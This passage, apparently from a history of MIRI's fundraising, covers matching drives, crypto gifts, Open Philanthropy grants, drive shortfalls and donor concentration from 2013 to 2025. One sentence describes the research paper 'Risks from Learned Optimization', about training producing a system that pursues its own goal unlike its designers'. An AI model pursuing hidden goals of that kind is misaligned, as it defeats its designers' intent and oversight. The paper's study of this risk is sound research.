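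WeTrust Spring, a platform for giving ether to charities, ran the most unusual match. It used a model by Vitalik Buterin, the largest donor to MIRI's 2017 drive, with Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl. Most matches depend only on how much people give, but this one also favours charities with many donors. In its basic form, if donors give c₁, c₂ and so on, the charity should receive a total of

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

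A single $100 donation gets no match, because the formula also yields $100. If four people give $25 each, the formula yields (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)² = $400, so the match is $300. An organiser with a limited pool has to scale the matches down. MIRI's supporters were unsure exactly which version WeTrust used, and some put considerable effort into working it out.

MIRI's supporters made 64 qualifying gifts worth 147.751 ether. The Lupus Foundation came second of the 18 charities, with 22 gifts worth 23.851 ether. If each charity's gifts had been equal in size, the basic formula would have given MIRI roughly eighteen times as much as the Lupus Foundation, although MIRI's donors had given only about six times as much. MIRI received over 91% of the matching funds, but gifts and match together came to only a little over $31,000.

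On Giving Tuesday, 27 November 2018, Facebook and PayPal offered $7 million to match gifts to charities dollar for dollar, up to $2,500 per gift, $20,000 per donor and $250,000 per charity. A donor who wanted the full $20,000 had to make eight separate gifts before the money ran out. It ran out within 16 seconds, compared with 86 seconds for the $2 million pool in 2017.

MIRI had given its supporters a sheet of tips, and some got up early to take part. In those few seconds, 11 people made 20 gifts worth $40,072. Donors who were a few seconds late got no match, so about two-thirds of the $61,023 that MIRI's supporters gave on Facebook that day was matched.

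The Double Up Drive added the most. Dan Smith and other poker players ran it with Raising for Effective Giving, as they had in 2017. According to MIRI (2018), they initially offered up to $200,000 for MIRI and Raising for Effective Giving to share. The drive grew much larger after Tom Crowley won a fantasy sports championship and gave half his winnings, $1.127 million. When the enlarged pool ran out a day early, his brother Martin matched all gifts that arrived on the last day.

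Hoskin disliked donation matches that a backer sets up for a single charity, but encouraged donors to use the Facebook and WeTrust matches. Like SV Gives before them, these were open to many organisations.

Effective Altruism Foundation (2019), a review by the parent organisation of Raising for Effective Giving, estimates how much of the Double Up Drive's $5.4 million people would have given anyway. It credits the foundation's work with all the matching money, because the backers had learned about effective altruism through the foundation, but with only about a fifth of what other donors gave. The one-fifth figure is a rough estimate by an interested party, though it is close to Kuhn's guess that a match raises donations by about 20%.

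### A smaller drive than in 2017

MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* reports that the drive raised $951,817 from 348 donors in five weeks. This was almost double the first target and about $250,000 short of the second. It was MIRI's second-largest drive until then. Excluding matching money, the total was about $600,000, slightly less than in summer 2015.

The drive raised 62% less than in 2017 but had only ten fewer donors, so there is no sign that supporters left in large numbers because of the new policy. Cryptocurrency prices had dropped sharply, and most of the fall came from cryptocurrency holders, who gave roughly $57,000 (about 6% of the total), compared with about $1.65 million in 2017 (including the poker players' match).

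Other giving seems to have fallen too. Excluding cryptocurrency and the matches from Facebook and the poker players, donations fell by roughly a quarter, from about $852,000 in 2017 to about $625,000 in 2018. Some donors may have given less because they could no longer see the research, and others because they thought MIRI had enough money after 2017. Hoskin gave both reasons for his decision, and the totals don't show how much each contributed to the decline.

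In 2018 MIRI raised just over $5.1 million from 637 contributors, 16% fewer than in 2017. The number of new donors fell by 27%. The policy can't explain much of either decline, because MIRI announced it less than six weeks before the year ended.

The Effective Altruism Foundation also tried to raise money from cryptocurrency holders in 2018. It spent about 100 hours on this and received no major donations. It stopped for that reason and others, including a decision to concentrate on research into the worst outcomes AI could cause, which it thought would be hard to raise money for outside effective altruism. MIRI, however, received $1.02 million outside its fundraiser from an anonymous Ethereum investor in Canada. This was its largest gift from an individual up to then, and it came through a fund that let Canadian supporters receive a tax benefit.

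## 2019 and 2020: a missed target and no formal drive

MIRI asked the public for $1 million in December 2019 and raised about $600,000, missing its lowest target for the first time since 2016. The shortfall did little harm this time because large grants were paying for a growing share of its budget. In 2020 those grants were big enough that MIRI held no formal fundraiser.

### Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant

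In April 2019, MIRI (2019) announced a two-year grant of $2,112,500 from Open Philanthropy, on top of the three-year grant from 2017. Open Philanthropy raised the new grant to $2,652,500 in November. Even without that increase, its support for MIRI rose from $1.4 million in 2018 to about $2.31 million in 2019. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports work on threats to humanity's survival, gave another $600,000.

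Open Philanthropy had also changed how it set the size of its grant. In 2016 three of its staff had weighed a long technical review. In 2019 a small committee of staff and outside advisers voted on grants to several effective altruist organisations, and Open Philanthropy averaged the votes. It said only that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. An average can hide wide disagreement, since a committee split evenly between $1 million and $4 million gives the same average as one that unanimously wants $2.5 million. Other donors could therefore learn less from the size of this grant than from the published reviews of 2016.

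### Why MIRI asked for $1 million

MIRI's hiring had gone better than it had feared early in the year. It had aimed to add about ten research staff in two years and had added eight, with a ninth due to start in February 2020. The ninth would bring the team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial. The recruits included Evan Hubinger, a former OpenAI intern, and Jeremy Schlatter, a software engineer who had worked at OpenAI and Google. In its appeal, MIRI (2019) said it expected to add about ten more by the end of 2021.

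This growth cost more than MIRI had forecast. It had told donors in 2018 that it would spend between $4.4 million and $5.5 million in 2019, but it spent about $6 million. For 2020 it expected to spend between $6.4 million and $7.4 million, with $6.8 million as its best guess.

MIRI based the target on its runway. Another $1 million would let it start 2020 with enough money for 1.25 to 1.5 years. At $6.8 million a year, $1 million pays for less than eight weeks, so MIRI would have had more than a year of runway even if the fundraiser had raised nothing. When a reader on the EA Forum asked whether any large grants were coming, MIRI (2019) replied that it had already counted those it knew of or thought very likely, but had left out grants whose size or arrival was uncertain.

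In 2018 MIRI had followed a different rule, under which each year's income should pay for the next year's spending. MIRI's tax filings put its contributions in 2019 at $4.55 million, or about $3.95 million without the drive. By the old rule, the target would have been roughly

$6.8 million − $3.95 million = $2.85 million.

MIRI did not explain why it had dropped the rule. It had started to cover part of its spending from reserves, and its filing for 2019 shows a deficit of $1.29 million, the first since 2011.

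Donors also had a short report on the unpublished research. Soares wrote that progress had been slower than he expected and that he was disappointed by how much time had gone into clearing up his own confusion. But he felt less confused each week and predicted exciting results on the main problems "reasonably soon".

Among the published work, MIRI gave most prominence to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Hubinger had written with four co-authors. The paper concerns the possibility that training produces a system that pursues its own goal, which may differ from the one its designers trained it for. Soares had illustrated this danger in 2018 with evolution and birth control.

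### What the drive raised

MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* reports that the drive raised $601,120 from more than 259 donors. This was 37% less than in 2018 and $399,000 short of the target. The counted number of donors fell 26%, from 348, but the actual fall was smaller because MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one person and had many more of them than usual. MIRI thought this increase might be due to new privacy laws.

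About a fifth of the total came from Facebook's match on Giving Tuesday, 3 December. MIRI's *Giving Tuesday 2019* (2019) reports that supporters gave $77,325 that day and that Facebook matched $45,915 of it. MIRI had hoped to receive $100,000, the most Facebook would match for any one charity. According to EA Giving Tuesday, a volunteer project that helps effective altruists use the match, Facebook lowered its limit on single gifts about half an hour before the match began, so large donors had to hurry through several payments. Facebook matched 59% of the money MIRI's donors gave, compared with 52% for the project's donors as a group.

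The missing $399,000 would have paid for about three weeks of MIRI's work in 2020. MIRI estimated its runway after the drive at 1.2 to 1.4 years. Its tax filings support this estimate, since its net assets of $8.62 million at the end of 2019 would have lasted 1.27 years at the planned rate of spending. MIRI had also counted on $600,000 from BERI in early 2020 but received $300,000, a shortfall nearly as large as the fundraiser's.

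### Eight explanations for the shortfall

MIRI listed eight possible reasons for the result. It said that several could be true at once and that it did not know how much each had mattered.

The first was the price of cryptocurrency, especially ether, which was much lower than during the 2017 drive. Some donors had told MIRI that they were waiting for a better price. This helps explain why MIRI raised so much less than in 2017, but prices had already collapsed by the 2018 drive, when cryptocurrency holders gave only about $57,000. Even if they gave nothing in 2019, that would account for less than a sixth of the drop from 2018 to 2019.

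Waiting turned out to be a sensible plan for these donors. MIRI's figures for the WeTrust match imply that one ether was worth at most about $210 in November 2018. When Vitalik Buterin gave 1,050 ether in 2021, MIRI valued the gift at $4,378,159, or about $4,170 per ether, roughly twenty times as much.

MIRI also took part in only one counterfactual match, compared with three in 2018, and suggested that this had made giving less attractive to supporters who wanted their money to go further. The loss of the matching money itself probably mattered more. In 2018 the poker players, Facebook and PayPal, and WeTrust added about $289,000 in total, while in 2019 Facebook added $45,915. The difference of $243,000 is about 70% of the drop in the drive total.

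Excluding these matches, the drive total fell from about $663,000 to $555,000, or 16%. Both figures still include employer matching because MIRI did not report the 2019 amount. Support for MIRI therefore declined much less than the full totals did. But lower matching can't fully explain the missed target, since another $243,000 in matching would have brought the drive to only about $844,000.

Chance may account for the rest. MIRI wrote that one to four large donors usually have a strong effect on the result, and that many of them give only once or occasionally. In 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000, and only two people gave more than $50,000. One more gift the size of Christian Calderon's $367,575 donation in 2017 would have brought the drive within about $31,000 of its target.

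The most serious explanation for MIRI was its policy of not publishing most new results. Several donors had said that they disagreed with the policy or could no longer tell whether MIRI deserved their money. MIRI cited what donors had said as evidence for this explanation and the one about ether, but not for the other six.

The policy's effect is hard to measure because MIRI announced it four days before the 2018 drive opened. Hoskin gave nothing in 2018, partly because of the policy, so comparing the 2018 and 2019 drives misses donors like him. If secrecy caused the whole 16% decline in other giving, it cost MIRI about $107,000 compared with 2018, around a quarter of the shortfall against its target. The policy did not stop Open Philanthropy from giving more, but Open Philanthropy, unlike ordinary donors, had seen some of MIRI's earlier work in private.

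MIRI also mentioned changes to US tax law that took effect in 2018. Americans can deduct gifts from their taxable income only if they itemise, which is worthwhile only when their deductions total more than the standard deduction available to everyone. The new law raised the standard deduction to about $12,000 for a single person. A donor with no other deductions who gives $10,000 every year therefore gains nothing by itemising, but one who gives $20,000 every second year can deduct about $8,000 more than the standard deduction in those years. MIRI considered running future drives across the new year so that donors could choose which tax year to give in.

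The law could have moved some gifts from December 2019 into 2018 or 2020, but it applied equally to the 2018 drive, so it is a weak explanation for the fall from 2018 to 2019. Under the same law, GiveWell, a charity evaluator with a similar audience, found that donors of every size gave more to its recommended charities in 2019. Its figures are incomplete because European privacy rules had led some of the charities to share less information about their donors.

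Donors may also have thought MIRI had become too large for their gifts to matter much. Its spending nearly tripled between 2017 and 2019, so a $5,000 gift covered about 21 hours of spending in 2017 but only about 7 hours in 2019. Donors could reasonably wonder whether the later gift did less good, though that would depend on what the additional staff achieved.

Large grants could also have led donors to give less, although MIRI did not include them among its eight reasons for the shortfall. A donor who suspected in December that an institution would soon make up any shortfall would have been right. In April MIRI had known only that Open Philanthropy would give at least $1.06 million in 2020, and it ended up giving $4.38 million. The increase was about eight times the drive's shortfall. There is no direct evidence that donors gave less because they expected this.

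Another reason MIRI offered was that some supporters who had been earning to give had changed careers to work on the problems directly, influenced by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to effective altruists. MIRI gave no numbers, and a gradual trend like this is unlikely to have caused much of a fall in a single year.

MIRI had also tended to tell donors that money was worth more now than later, as Soares did in 2015, so some may have given in 2017 or 2018 what they would otherwise have given in 2019. But in December 2017 MIRI told long-time supporters that it might be a better year than usual to give elsewhere, which would have had the opposite effect.

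### No formal fundraiser in 2020

In February 2020, two months after the drive closed, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $7,703,750 for general support. The committee again set the amount. Open Philanthropy's grant page does not state a term, but MIRI (2020) called it a two-year grant and its largest to date. Together with the second half of the grant announced in April 2019, it came to

($7.70 million + $1.06 million) ÷ 2 = $4.38 million a year,

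about 60% of MIRI's expected budgets for 2020 and 2021. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had wanted to cover about half.

Most of the money, $6,243,750, came from Good Ventures. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was to provide the other $1.46 million. Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with him, and other funders paid his share.

By 21 December MIRI had also received $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on long-term risks, and about $1.1 million from everyone else. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that MIRI would hold no formal fundraiser that winter because it had already had strong support that year and its research programme was in transition. He still welcomed donations but set no target or deadline. MIRI would make its case to donors once its plans were more settled.

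MIRI held no formal drive in 2020, but its income was the highest it had been up to then. According to the tax filings, it received $7.63 million in contributions, compared with $5.85 million in 2017. The 2020 figure is about $1.2 million more than the sums Bourgon listed, and gifts in the last ten days of December may explain part of the difference. MIRI spent nearly all of the year's contributions. Its spending rose above $7.4 million because, during the pandemic, it moved many of its staff out of Berkeley to shared houses in more rural areas.

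In 2024 MIRI confirmed that it had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019. It explained that it had enough money from large gifts in 2020 and 2021, and had needed less after reducing its research plans.

### "Largely failed"

Those plans had changed because the work begun in 2017 had gone badly. Soares wrote in the same year-end update that the project he had been most excited about, the search for an alternative to gradient descent, had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said more mildly that the research had made less concrete progress than expected and that MIRI was scaling it back.

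Soares did not know whether the researchers had carried out the idea badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was wrong. He thought they had been moving too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive. The cause mattered to donors because a sound theory might deserve another attempt by different researchers, but if the theory was wrong, the sceptics of 2018 had been right. Most of the work was unpublished, so outsiders could not investigate the cause themselves.

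MIRI had asked donors to fund ten new staff for this research. A year earlier, Soares had expected exciting results soon, and MIRI had told donors that more researchers would mean faster progress. Now some of the staff on these projects were leaving, others were trying to rescue the work, and the rest were moving to something else. MIRI spent about $19.5 million from 2017 to 2020, and roughly a fifth of that came from the three public drives. The new directions were its largest focus in those years, but it did not publish what they cost.

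MIRI deserves credit for plainly reporting a failure that nobody outside MIRI could have proved. The admission is also more credible than the earlier reports of steady progress, because it gave donors a reason to stop giving.

MIRI continued its other research and made some of it public. Bourgon singled out two results that addressed problems from "Embedded Agency". Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" let researchers compare different ways of drawing the boundary between a decision-maker and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's "infra-Bayesianism" describes how a machine could reason when the truth may not be among the theories it can consider.

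### 2021 and 2025

In 2021 MIRI received 3,001 tokens of MakerDAO, a project that runs a digital currency designed to hold a stable value, from a donor it identified as the anonymous ether investor of May 2017. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829, about 26 times what the 2019 drive had raised, but could spend at most $2.5 million of the proceeds in each of the next four years. Its next formal fundraiser was in December 2025, with a goal of $6 million. According to MIRI, about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, three times the 2019 total, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching funds, which left the drive $2.6 million short. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete the goal, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune funds Good Ventures, gave another $10 million.

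## Who gave, and how much came from a few people

When MIRI ran annual fundraisers, hundreds of people gave each year, but a few very large gifts supplied much of the money. Its income was similarly uneven in 2026, when Moskovitz's $10 million gift was almost three times what the whole 2025 drive had raised.

### How the larger donors found MIRI

By the spring of 2014 MIRI had asked nearly everyone who gave more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across it and why they gave. About 35 people answered, and about 70% of them had found MIRI through Yudkowsky's writing. According to MIRI, 21 came through his posts on LessWrong or on Overcoming Bias, the blog where he wrote before LessWrong existed, and four came through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his long fan fiction about a Harry Potter who has studied science.

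Nearly all the donors surveyed said they gave partly because they thought MIRI's mission was highly important. About half also mentioned the new focus on technical research and its results. This somewhat supports the decision to sell the Singularity Summit and concentrate on mathematics, but the survey would have missed anyone who had stopped giving because of it.

MIRI also reported that it had always found it very difficult to gain donors who had not already spent a long time with ideas from effective altruism, applied rationality or the study of catastrophic risks. It decided to keep looking for donors in those communities, and usually to direct new contacts there before pressing them for a donation.

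The survey is only weak evidence for that strategy. MIRI surveyed only large donors, so the answers don't show how people who gave $20 or $100 found MIRI. The sample was small, the answers depended on memory, and admirers of Yudkowsky may have been more likely to reply. Also, a charity that mostly asks for money in a few communities will get most of its donors from them.

Some of the largest later gifts came from cryptocurrency investors and poker players. The poker players had learned about effective altruism through the organisation behind Raising for Effective Giving, and the cryptocurrency investor Jed McCaleb had been thinking of giving before MIRI contacted him. Neither case shows that MIRI's appeals could win over the outsiders it had trouble reaching.

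### One donor's four months

MIRI also published one anonymous supporter's account of deciding to give, *Donor Story #1*. The donor writes that they became convinced through the forum LessWrong that Friendly AI was a more pressing problem than the causes they had cared about before. They looked at MIRI's papers and checked some facts, but mostly after they were already persuaded.

One of this donor's biggest reasons for trusting MIRI was Karnofsky's 2012 critique, which had argued against donating to it. The donor thought Karnofsky's proposal for tool AI was plainly mistaken, then found that Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had rejected it for similar reasons. The donor concluded that very few capable people understood the problem, and that MIRI employed some of them.

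The donor saw the danger in this reasoning. They had learned about the subject from Yudkowsky, so they expected to be biased towards his views, and they were dismissing intelligent critics rather quickly. They spent four months trying to correct for this and came to respect the opposing views more, but did not change their mind. They finally sent the money because of the summer matching challenge.

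This donor's story suggests that a match could give someone who was already convinced a reason to stop postponing a gift. MIRI may have gained little from such a donor except an earlier payment, though people who postpone a gift sometimes never make it. This is one story that MIRI chose to publish, so it can't show what donors in general were like.

### The ten drives

The table covers every drive from summer 2013 to 2019, using the donor counts and totals MIRI published for each. It leaves out SV Gives, which MIRI shared with other charities. The dates are the planned ones, although donors filled the winter 2013 and 2014 matches early.

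| Drive | Dates | Match cap or targets | Drive total | Donors | Mean per donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2013 | 8 July to 15 August | $200,000 cap | $400,000 | "dozens" | unknown |
| Winter 2013 | until 15 January 2014 | $250,000 cap | about $333,000 to $400,000 (calculated) | not stated | unknown |
| Summer 2014 | 21 July to 15 August | $200,000 cap | just over $400,000 | 116 | about $3,450 |
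| Winter 2014 | 1 December to 10 January 2015 | $100,000 cap | $200,000 | 83 | $2,410 |
| Summer 2015 | 17 July to 31 August | $250,000 to $6 million | $631,957 | 263 | $2,403 |
| Winter 2015 | December | $150,000 to $6 million | $351,298 | 175 | $2,007 |
| Autumn 2016 | 16 September to 31 October | $750,000 to $1.25 million | $589,248 | 251 | $2,348 |
| Winter 2017 | December | $625,000 to $1.25 million | $2,504,625 | 358 | $6,996 |
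| Winter 2018 | 26 November to 31 December | $500,000 and $1.2 million | $951,817 | 348 | $2,735 |
| Winter 2019 | 2 to 31 December | $1 million | $601,120 | more than 259 | at most $2,321 |

The ten drives raised about $7 million, and the 2017 drive alone raised more than a third of it.

MIRI's later corrections to these figures were mostly small. Its *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) counted 258 donors and $629,123 for the summer, which raises the mean from $2,403 to $2,438. Its *2016 in review* (2017) increased the autumn 2016 total to $595,947. The largest correction was to winter 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *Why MIRI Matters, and Other MIRI News* (2016) reprinted a count of 176 people and $351,411, but MIRI later reduced the total to $328,148, which would lower the mean to about $1,870.

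Matching money matters more when comparing average gifts. In summer 2014, three backers gave half the total, and the average gift from everyone else was about $1,720. The average gift in the 2018 drive was also about $1,720, excluding matching money. The summer 2015 average needs no such adjustment, but it includes gifts from some of the large donors who would previously have provided the matching money.

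The mean donation fell by about 30% between summer 2014 and summer 2015, counting the backers' money in both years, while the number of donors more than doubled. The record total in 2015 therefore came from more people giving.

### What the average hides

Hardly any donors in 2017 gave close to the mean of $6,996. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) lists the largest gifts and gives totals for two groups of smaller ones, which shows how the money was distributed. In the donor numbers below, the poker players' match is separate from the 358 donors.

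| Source | Donors | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four largest named gifts | 4 | $1,290,796 | 52% |
| Poker players' match | | $300,000 | 12% |
| Gifts of $5,000 to $50,000 | 42 | $631,595 | 25% |
| Gifts of $500 to $5,000 | 75 | $113,556 | 5% |
| Everything else | about 237 | about $169,000 | 7% |

The four largest gifts, from Vitalik Buterin, Christian Calderon, BERI and Marius van Voorden, made up just over half the total. About two-thirds of the donors are in the last row, and nearly all of them must have given less than $500. The median gift was therefore below $500, less than a fourteenth of the mean. The last row probably includes some employer matching, so these donors may have given less than 7% of the money.

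Without the four largest gifts and the match, the 2017 mean drops to about $2,580, close to the means for the other years. This explains how the fundraiser's total could fall by 62% in 2018 while the number of donors fell only from 358 to 348. The four gifts and the match came to $1.59 million, slightly more than the $1.55 million decline. This comparison overstates ordinary giving in 2018, because that year's total included about $350,000 of matching money.

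A charity could lose most of its small donors without much immediate effect on its budget. If all 237 people in the last row had given nothing in 2017, MIRI would still have raised almost twice its highest target. But small donors can become large ones, as some of the ten new large donors in winter 2013 may have done.

MIRI's annual reviews also break down each year's donations by whether they came from small, mid-sized, large or very large donors. Muehlhauser thought the distributions for 2012 to 2014 were fairly typical of nonprofits of MIRI's size, though he gave no figures for other charities. According to MIRI, the share from large donors rose from 26% to 31% in 2015, while small donors gave a little less than in 2014, when SV Gives had brought in an unusually large amount of small gifts. In 2016 all four groups gave proportionally more. Growth before the cryptocurrency boom was therefore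 fairly broad, even though the largest gifts affected the totals most.

### Donors who came back

The drive counts cover only some of MIRI's contributors. In 2017, MIRI had 745 contributors over the year, about twice as many as gave in December. Its yearly counts are less consistent than its totals. MIRI reported a 38% rise in contributors from 2016 to 2017, but its published count of 571 for 2016 implies a rise of 30%. For 2018, it reported 637 contributors and a fall of 16%, but the published counts imply a fall of 14%. MIRI probably corrected its donor records between reviews.

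MIRI published the most detail about returning donors for 2016. Of the 491 people and organisations that gave in 2015, 45% (about 220) gave again in 2016, so roughly 350 of that year's 571 contributors were new or had skipped a year. MIRI's retention of donors was about average, but its retention measured in dollars was 89%, which it compared with an average of 46% for a broad sample of American charities.

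MIRI did not explain how it calculated the 89%. An anonymous donor gave $219,000 in 2015, nearly 14% of that year's income, and MIRI called the gift a one-time contribution. If that donor did not give again, the 89% must include increases by returning donors, because retention would otherwise have been below 87%. If the national average leaves such increases out, the comparison is too favourable to MIRI.

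Even so, the two rates show that the 2015 donors who returned, fewer than half of the group, gave nearly as much as the whole group had given the year before. The same pattern appears in December 2016, when MIRI received about $430,000 without running a drive, more than in December 2014 or December 2015. MIRI concluded from its records that existing donors had waited until the end of the year to give, and that few of the late gifts came from new supporters.

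In 2018 the number of returning donors grew again, while the number of new donors fell by more than a quarter. Some fall was likely, because the cryptocurrency boom had made 2017 an exceptional year for attracting them.

Some donors from 2013 and 2014 were still giving in 2025. Rick Schwall helped fund the summer matches of 2013 and 2014, and MIRI thanked him for getting up early for Facebook's match in both 2018 and 2019. MIRI also named him among the larger donors to its 2025 drive, along with Edwin Evans, who had also backed the 2014 match. In the 2025 drive, 155 returning donors gave an average of about $7,200, roughly twice the average for the 195 new donors. About 50 people gave around $5,000 or more, almost the same number as in December 2017.

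Donors outside the United States supplied about 20% of MIRI's contributions in 2016 and 42% in 2017. Without the anonymous gift of $1.01 million in ether, the 2017 share would have been 25%. MIRI had begun arranging ways for supporters in other countries to get tax benefits, such as the fund the Canadian investor used in 2018.

Employers were another steady source, giving more than $180,000 in 2016 by matching their staff's donations. This was about a tenth of MIRI's income outside Open Philanthropy's grant. A charity can receive that much only if many of its supporters work for companies with generous matching.

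### Individuals and institutions

In the year from March 2013, MIRI received no grants from institutions, apart from free advertising from Google. McCaleb, Thiel and Tallinn together gave 56% ($875,000) of the roughly $1.57 million it received in cash and cryptocurrency. In calendar 2014, Thiel, McCaleb and the three backers of the summer match gave about 45%.

Institutions became important gradually. The table gives the grants that MIRI or the funders named, so the institutional shares are minimums.

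| Year | Total contributions | Main institutional funders | Institutional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.58 million | Future of Life Institute, $167,000 | 11% |
| 2016 | $2.29 million | Open Philanthropy and Future of Life Institute, $583,000 | 26% |
| 2017 | $5.85 million | Open Philanthropy and BERI, $1.45 million | 25% |
| 2018 | $5.1 million | Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, $1.93 million | 38% |
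| 2019 | $4.55 million | Open Philanthropy and BERI, $2.91 million | 64% |
| 2020 | $7.63 million | Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $5.28 million | 69% |

Some gifts could be classed as coming from either individuals or institutions. Open Philanthropy distributed mostly Moskovitz's fortune, and the Long-Term Future Fund pools money from many donors. The table counts both as institutions because people other than the original donors assessed MIRI and decided how much to give. It counts gifts from Thiel's foundation as gifts from Thiel, and money that passed through Raising for Effective Giving as gifts from individuals.

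Most of MIRI's donors were always individuals, and individuals also gave most of the money in the fundraisers. The largest institutional gift that MIRI named in its account of the 2017 fundraiser was $100,000 from BERI, about 4% of the total. Individuals also provided most of MIRI's income for the whole year in 2018, but not in 2019 or 2020. Open Philanthropy alone provided about half of the 2019 income.

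The shift happened because institutional grants were about five times as large in 2019 as in 2016, while other income, mostly from individuals, rose only temporarily. That other income went from about $1.7 million in 2016 to $4.4 million in 2017, then fell back to about $1.6 million in 2019. Individuals were therefore giving about as much as before the cryptocurrency boom, but MIRI's budget was much larger.

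Most of these totals are MIRI's own, but tax filings support some of them. MIRI's total for 2014 differs from its filing by one dollar, and its total for 2017 matches the filing after rounding. The totals for 2019 and 2020 come from the filings themselves. Filings cover calendar years, so we can't use them to check the total for the year from March 2013. From 2016, when MIRI raised more than $2 million, California law also required an independent accountant to audit its annual financial statement. MIRI warned that the contributions in its reviews might differ slightly from the audited figures.

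Open Philanthropy's general grants to MIRI from 2016 to 2020, plus $150,000 to help people retrain for AI safety work, add up to about $14.8 million, which agrees with the "almost $15 million" by June 2022 in the EA Forum's entry on MIRI. About $9.8 million of this was for the years up to 2020, or 39% of MIRI's income from 2016 to 2020. The four public fundraisers in those years raised $4.6 million, or 18% of that income.

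Dependence on a few funders was common among organisations with similar supporters. GiveWell received 66% of its operating funding in 2019 from Open Philanthropy and its 14 largest individual donors. MIRI received about the same share that year from two funders, Open Philanthropy and BERI. If either had stopped giving, MIRI could have lost more than a successful fundraiser would bring in. BERI's grant was almost exactly as large as that December's fundraiser.
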